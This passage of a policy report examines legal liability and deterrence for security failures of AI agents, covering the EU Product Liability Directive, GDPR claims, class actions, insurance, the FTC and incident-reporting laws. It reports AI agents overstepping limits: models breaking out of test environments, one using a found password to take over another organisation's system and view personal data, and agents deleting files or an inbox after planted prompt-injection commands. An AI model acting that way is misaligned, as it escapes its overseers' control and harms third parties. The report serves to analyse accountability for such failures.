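A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and a security flaw can make it defective. A maker that can still update its software is liable if it fails to supply a necessary security fix. Warnings are not enough to make a defective product safe. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm.

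The directive covers only some kinds of loss:

- death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless the owner used it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner did not use for work.

The accounting firm's client cannot recover under the directive, which covers destroyed data but leaves leaks to the GDPR. The woman whose agent paid a stranger $5,000 cannot recover under it either, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

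The law makes it easier for victims with a covered loss to prove their case. If a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product lacks activity logs that the law requires. If a case is too technical for the claimant to prove, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely, and she does not have to explain how the AI works. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

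A hacker's involvement does not reduce what the maker owes. The drafters did this to protect consumers, and gave the example of a third party exploiting a security flaw. Without this rule, the victim would usually go uncompensated for the share of the blame a court gave the hacker, as the sofa buyer would in some American states. The maker may still pay less if the victim was careless, for instance by not installing an update. A contract cannot limit this liability, so a cap in the terms of use, like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, would have no effect.

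### Which countries are ready

Unlike the GDPR, the Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which are due by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws. Twelve more countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft in early December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Northern Ireland also has to adopt the rules, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

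Victims in a country that misses the deadline cannot enforce the directive directly against a company. They would have to persuade a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the directive, or sue the government for being late.

National laws will also differ. Most of the drafts compared in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) let a maker avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time, but Finland's does not. That defence should rarely help makers in prompt injection cases, because researchers have described the attack publicly since 2022.

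### The deleted photographs

Suppose that in 2027 a German user's agent opens a page like the one Forcepoint found, which contains a planted command to delete files. The agent obeys and deletes 20 years of family photographs from her laptop.

She would first need to check when the agent reached the market. If the company released it before 9 December 2026, the 1985 rules apply, and it is unclear whether they cover software. A later update brings the agent under the new rules only if the update is a substantial change. Vendors and claimants will probably argue about this often in the first few years, because companies update AI products frequently.

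If the new rules apply, she has to show a defect. The vendor will argue that nobody can build an agent immune to planted text, and that a product is not defective just because a better one exists. She can answer that the public is entitled to expect an agent to ask before it deletes a folder, however good the model is. Her argument seems stronger, though no court has considered it. If she had switched off a confirmation step, the court might reduce her compensation.

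Her photographs are private data, so their loss counts as damage. Any that she also used to advertise a small business would not count, because the directive excludes data that people use for work, even occasionally. A laptop that she used for both work and private purposes would still count as property. She could claim €600 for a specialist to recover the files, but nothing if she could restore them from a backup at no cost.

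If the photographs are gone for good, their value is hard to put in money. The directive leaves compensation for distress to national law, and German law mostly reserves it for injuries to the person. She might do better under Article 82 of the GDPR, since the regulation treats accidental destruction of personal data, as well as disclosure, as a breach. But she would have to show that the vendor was responsible for handling files on her own laptop.

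### Small sums, and few ways to combine them

A claim over a leak is easier to bring in Europe than in most American federal courts, but often hardly worth bringing. Few people will hire a lawyer and risk paying the other side's costs for an award of €100. SKW Schwarz explains that in Germany, Article 82 serves only to compensate, not to punish or deter, so several breaches do not automatically increase the award.

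American lawyers solve this problem with class actions. In the MOVEit litigation, Bank of America and Ernst & Young paid only $12.50 a person, but the payment covered nearly 200,000 people, for a total of about $2.5 million. If 300 of the accounting firm's 10,000 German clients sued and won €100 each, the firm would pay €30,000 in compensation.

An EU directive adopted in 2020 requires every country to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, sue on behalf of groups, including over data protection and defective products. Its rules have applied since June 2023. Each country decides whether people have to sign up. The Netherlands generally includes its own residents unless they opt out, so a Dutch case can come close to an American class action. German consumers have to register. The federation of German consumer organisations brought a group case against Meta over the Facebook data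 in December 2024. About six million affected users were in Germany, so Meta would owe €600 million if all of them claimed €100, but far less if most never register.

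## Whether lawsuits make companies secure their systems better

Supporters of data-breach suits usually claim that the suits compensate victims and that the threat of paying makes companies careful in advance. The threat can only work if a company expects lawsuits to cost it more than the precautions would. If 300 German clients won €30,000 from the accounting firm, the firm might consider that a small loss and change nothing.

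### A formula for deterrence

A company that thought only about lawsuits would pay for a precaution when

**R × D × S × V × A > C**

- R is how much the precaution lowers the chance of a leak in a given year.
- D is the chance that a leak comes to light.
- S is the chance that someone who can get into court then sues.
- V is the chance that the claim survives long enough to earn a settlement or a judgment.
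- A is the amount the company pays.
- C is the yearly cost of the precaution.

The accounting firm could have an employee approve every outgoing client file for $6,000 a year. Suppose this would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 5% to 1%, so R is 4%. Suppose also that 80% of leaks are discovered, half of those lead to a suit, and half of the suits end in a payment. One leak in five would then lead to a payment. These chances are guesses, but the payment amounts come from real settlements.

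Equifax, another big credit reporting agency, lost the data of about 147 million people in 2017. It agreed to a settlement fund of $380.5 million, with up to $125 million more if needed, according to Edgeworth Economics' *Value of Personal Information and Data Breach Class Action Settlements*. The basic fund comes to $2.59 a person. *Post-Spokeo Data Breach Defendants Can't Get Spooked*, written by defence lawyers, reviewed 19 older settlements and found averages from nothing to $13.63 a person. The table applies such payments to the firm's 10,000 clients.

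| Payment per person | Cost to the firm of paying all 10,000 | Yearly saving if every leak ends in payment | Yearly saving if one in five does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax fund, $2.59 | $25,900 | $1,040 | $210 |
| Bank of America and Ernst & Young over MOVEit, $12.50 | $125,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Highest of the 19 older settlements, $13.63 | $136,300 | $5,450 | $1,090 |
| Minimum under California's privacy act, $107 | $1,070,000 | $42,800 | $8,560 |

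At all three settlement rates, the approval step would cost the firm more than it saves it, even if every leak led to a payment. Each leak would cost the clients $400,000, so the step would save them an expected $16,000 a year, but the firm has little reason to take most of that saving into account.

Standing affects how much a company would owe as well as its chance of being sued. In Virginia's federal courts at most 600 of the clients could claim damages, so at $12.50 each the firm would owe $7,500. The approval step would save it $60 a year.

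The formula leaves out the legal fees a firm must pay even if it wins, and the clients it would lose. For many companies the lost business matters more. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber insurance claim. A company can therefore have good reasons to secure its systems even where nobody can sue it.

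### What researchers have measured

The best-known study of data breach suits is now dated. Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti published it in 2014, using court records from more than 230 federal suits filed between 2000 and 2010. They compared breaches that led to suits with breaches that did not, then suits that settled with suits that did not. The odds of a suit were 3.5 times higher when people had suffered financial harm. (If 4% of breaches without such harm led to a suit, about 13% of breaches with it would.) Companies settled 30% more often when plaintiffs alleged a financial loss or a court had certified a class.

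The odds of a suit were also six times lower when the company had offered free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, so the offer may not explain the whole gap. But a company that read the study would see a way to reduce its legal risk after a breach without fixing its systems.

All of this predates *Clapper* and *TransUnion* and comes from a time when lawyers filed a couple of dozen suits a year, compared with more than 1,800 class actions in 2025. The study also did not examine whether companies that were sued spent more on security afterwards, which deterrence depends on.

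Romanosky and Acquisti came closer to that question in an earlier study with Rahul Telang. States began requiring companies to tell people about breaches in different years, so the study compared identity theft reports before and after the laws took effect, from 2002 to 2009. The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6% on average. Some companies may have become more careful to avoid sending embarrassing letters, but the letters may also have helped victims protect themselves, and the study could not separate the two effects. In 2016 Romanosky estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company less than $200,000, about 0.4% of its yearly revenue. If so, spending little on security may make financial sense for many companies.

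There is no comparable research on AI systems. The suits over Mercor, Drift and Hugging Face are too recent for anyone to compare the defendants' security spending before and after, and AI companies don't publish their security budgets in a form that would allow the comparison.

### Where the money goes

Jones Day (2020), a law firm that defends companies, studied 110 consumer fraud class action settlements that federal courts approved between 2010 and 2018. In "claims-made" settlements, where the company pays only people who send in a form, class members received on average 23% of the settlement. Across all the settlements, only a small fraction of class members received any money. Jones Day has an interest in this finding, but Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff found something similar in 2019. Typically, 9% of people filed a claim.

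The lawyers do better. In the Equifax case they asked for $77.5 million, about a fifth of the basic fund, and $2,500 for each of the 96 class representatives, according to the *Declaration of Professor Robert Klonoff*, which they commissioned to support their request.

High legal fees are a serious objection to class actions as compensation but a weaker one to class actions as deterrence, because Equifax pays the same amount whether the money goes to victims or lawyers. Few lawyers would bring a case for 147 million people without the prospect of a large fee. Claims-made settlements are worse for both compensation and deterrence because the company keeps whatever nobody claims, so a company that announces a settlement worth up to $10 million may pay far less.

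Copyright settlements can be much larger per person. Authors sued Anthropic for downloading pirated books, and it agreed to destroy the files and pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The payment per book was more than a thousand times what the Equifax fund held for each person. American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim at least $750 per work without proving a loss, and Anthropic faced claims over hundreds of thousands of works. Most state laws set no such minimum for data-breach victims.

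### Lawsuits and the truth about a breach

Daniel Solove has complained for years that breach suits are weak. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, he points out that a company whose dam bursts and floods a town has to pay for the damage, but when a company loses the data of more people than live in any town, judges often rule that nobody was harmed. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil went further for AI, arguing that when an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Otherwise, a company would have no financial reason to prevent the part of a disaster that it could not pay for.

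Supporters also value lawsuits for the information they uncover, because a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can demand internal documents. In 2020 a judge in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside security company's report on how a hacker had obtained the records of about 100 million people in the United States.

Companies learned from that order. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who handle breaches. They found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation to keep its findings confidential, tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and limit which of the company's staff may read the conclusions. In these cases the threat of a suit makes security worse, because the engineers who have to fix the system may never see the best explanation of how it failed.

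Secrecy about technical findings is the most damaging point against relying on courts, because larger payouts would give lawyers more reason to withhold them. Changing the rules on evidence, for instance by protecting technical findings less than legal advice, would fix this more easily than abandoning the suits would.

The problem could be worse with AI agents. To learn why an assistant obeyed a planted instruction, engineers need to rerun the assistant on the same messages and record what happens. A lawyer worried about a lawsuit might tell them not to. Even a state with subpoena powers may get little information, as California's attorney general complains in the suit over the Hugging Face attack.

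### Settlements that require better security

Morrison Foerster's *Data Breach* notes that settlements typically commit the company to security changes for a set period. Equifax agreed to spend at least $1 billion on security and related technology over five years, or about $6.80 for each person affected. That spending may be worth more to many victims than their share of the settlement fund.

Morrison Foerster adds that some of these changes would have happened without the suit. Equifax seems to be an example. Before it settled in July 2019, it had announced plans to spend an extra $1.25 billion on technology and security between 2018 and 2020. The settlement still gave a court power to enforce the promise after the public had lost interest. Adobe's settlement, which paid class members $0 on average, required security measures and an audit. That could be better than $2 each, if someone checks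 that the company complies.

### Which came first

In the cases in this report, most of the known fixes came before any lawsuit. Chrysler recalled its hackable Jeeps within days of the *Wired* article. Microsoft repaired Copilot before the flaw became public, and OpenAI dropped Mixpanel as soon as it announced the breach.

Anthropic is a similar case. The public version of its share-offering document, filed on 26 October 2026, describes a pause of more than a month in the early training of its next large model while it improved protection against theft of the model's weights. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the filing also revealed that four models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. The environment was meant to be offline, but a mistake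 during testing with an outside partner had left it connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic then suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier training environments. It made these changes before the four nonprofits sued it on 12 November.

The threat of lawsuits may still have had an effect despite this order of events, since deterrence is supposed to work before anyone sues. But people inside a company also fear bad publicity, angry customers, regulators and thieves, and no outsider can tell how much each fear contributed.

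One case suggests that lawsuits may not make companies more careful. Contractors began suing in April 2026 over the first attack on LiteLLM, but its maker still did not cancel the exposed key that let an attacker in that October.

### What Anthropic tells investors

A company selling shares to the public has to describe its risks, and investors can sue if the description is misleading. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Anthropic warns that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

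Anthropic expects claims for negligence, defective products and failure to warn over what its agents do, and says nobody knows whether the law will treat an AI system as a product or a service. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports the company's warning that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for harm done by agents. If Anthropic tried to hold the woman with the hijacked agent to its cap, she might quote this warning. It would not carry much legal weight, because companies list every risk they can think of, but it shows that Anthropic's own lawyers consider it an open question whether the caps would hold.

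Businesses that buy from Anthropic may be better protected than consumers. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses or legal costs without limit. The article also reports that insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

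Shareholders may end up with the easiest route to court. If the share price fell because Anthropic had hidden a security failure, each investor could prove the loss with a brokerage statement. The person whose data the escaped model viewed would have a much harder time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance.

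### Insurers

Insurance could in theory do much of the work that lawsuits don't. An insurer that pays for leaks has a reason to charge careless companies more. If the accounting firm's insurer took $5,000 off its yearly premium for approving outgoing files, the approval step would be worth buying, since the firm already saves about $1,000 a year in expected payouts. (Strictly, the insurer would save that $1,000, so the discount would have to pass it on.)

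To set that discount, the insurer needs to know how much the step reduces losses, but it has few past claims to learn from. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurance company Armilla AI, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised login. For example, an agent that a company has allowed to fix its network might expose data while doing so. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes how an agent called OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director in Meta's AI division. Li writes that records of what such agents do are thin and that the same agent can behave differently each time.

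Insurers have responded differently depending on the type of policy. Most businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people and damage to their property. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so they covered it by default. In January 2026 the company that drafts the industry's standard forms introduced optional clauses that exclude claims "arising out of" generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). One clause excludes injury, property damage and some reputational and privacy harms, another excludes only the reputational and privacy harms, and a third excludes damage from finished products and work. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the clauses.

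Lyons thinks the insurers' worry is reasonable. A worker who misses a defect lets through one bad part, but a badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass thousands before anyone notices, and all the claims would arrive together. Insurers did much the same with hacking losses twenty years ago, taking them out of ordinary policies and selling separate cyber cover.

Cyber insurers have mostly kept AI within their coverage and are clarifying their policy wording. QBE, for instance, says it still covers an ordinary cyber incident when AI contributed to it. The accounting firm would probably be covered for a leak caused by instructions a stranger planted. It might not be covered if the assistant simply made an expensive decision, since some insurers may not count that as a cyber event.

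Insurance exclusions have mixed effects on security. A large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own mistakes, which gives it more reason to prevent them. A small one may go bankrupt, leaving victims with nothing, so the threat of a large judgment does little to deter it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a catastrophe could be too big for the whole insurance industry to cover, and one that might also be beyond insurers' expertise. Weil's proposal for punitive damages is meant for this kind of risk.

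### The Federal Trade Commission and incident reports

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without waiting for a victim who has standing. It must show that a practice is likely to cause consumers substantial harm, but it can consider the harm to all consumers together. Its orders usually last 20 years and often require regular outside checks of a company's security.

The orders have limits. Under its main statute, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking an order. Facebook broke a 2012 order and paid $5 billion in 2019. In 2018, a federal appeals court threw out an order against the medical laboratory LabMD because it required reasonable security without defining it. The FTC has since written more specific orders, but for AI agents it would have to decide which security measures to require, and engineers do not yet agree on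 those.

In October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic a formal demand for information about consumer protection, privacy and security. The month before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that their developers or the users instructing them would be liable. He also asked whether an innocent user should be held responsible for a result nobody expected. The woman looking for a sofa would be in that position if her agent had harmed someone else.

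Incident-reporting laws could raise D, the chance that a failure comes to light, but the ones for AI are narrow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified on that ground, though the law can also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so they do little to help a victim who needs evidence. New York passed a similar law in December 2025, with a 72-hour deadline. Breach-notification laws still matter more to most victims, but they cover leaked personal data, not an agent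 that deletes files or sends money.

### Changing the law

Statutory damages would change the amounts in the formula most. At California's minimum of $107 a person, the approval step was worth $8,560 a year to the firm and cost $6,000. But the penalties could be far out of proportion to the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that each scan of a worker's fingerprint was a separate violation. The fast-food chain White Castle said it could owe more than $17 billion, and the next year the state legislature limited damages to one award per person. Congress could not make statutory damages available to every victim by itself, because under *TransUnion* a federal court cannot award them to someone without a concrete injury. Victims like Bias and Shaw would still have to sue in state court.

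A duty to keep logs looks more useful for AI agents in particular. A tamper-proof record of what an agent read and did would make a hijacking easier to discover and prove, which would raise D and V. It would also give insurers data they lack. The new European product rules already let a court presume a defect when legally required logs are missing. Because logs of everything an assistant reads are sensitive, they would have to be stored securely and deleted after a fixed time.

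Two Senate bills proposed in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. One, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, states and the Justice Department sue their makers in federal court. That would settle one of the questions Anthropic calls open, but private plaintiffs would still need an injury under Article III. The other, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some suits over professionals' use of AI if the developers publish details of how their models work. Neither bill appears to have become law.

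Congress does not appear to have limited state AI law either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI rules. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress had still not passed the comprehensive bill that OpenAI and Anthropic support when California sued OpenAI under the state's own law in mid-November 2026.

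Negligence, breach of contract and California's Unfair Competition Law are all state law, and so are most of the claims against Mercor, Snowflake and OpenAI. If Congress overrode state claims over AI without replacing them, even victims with a clear injury and obvious standing would have no claim to bring.
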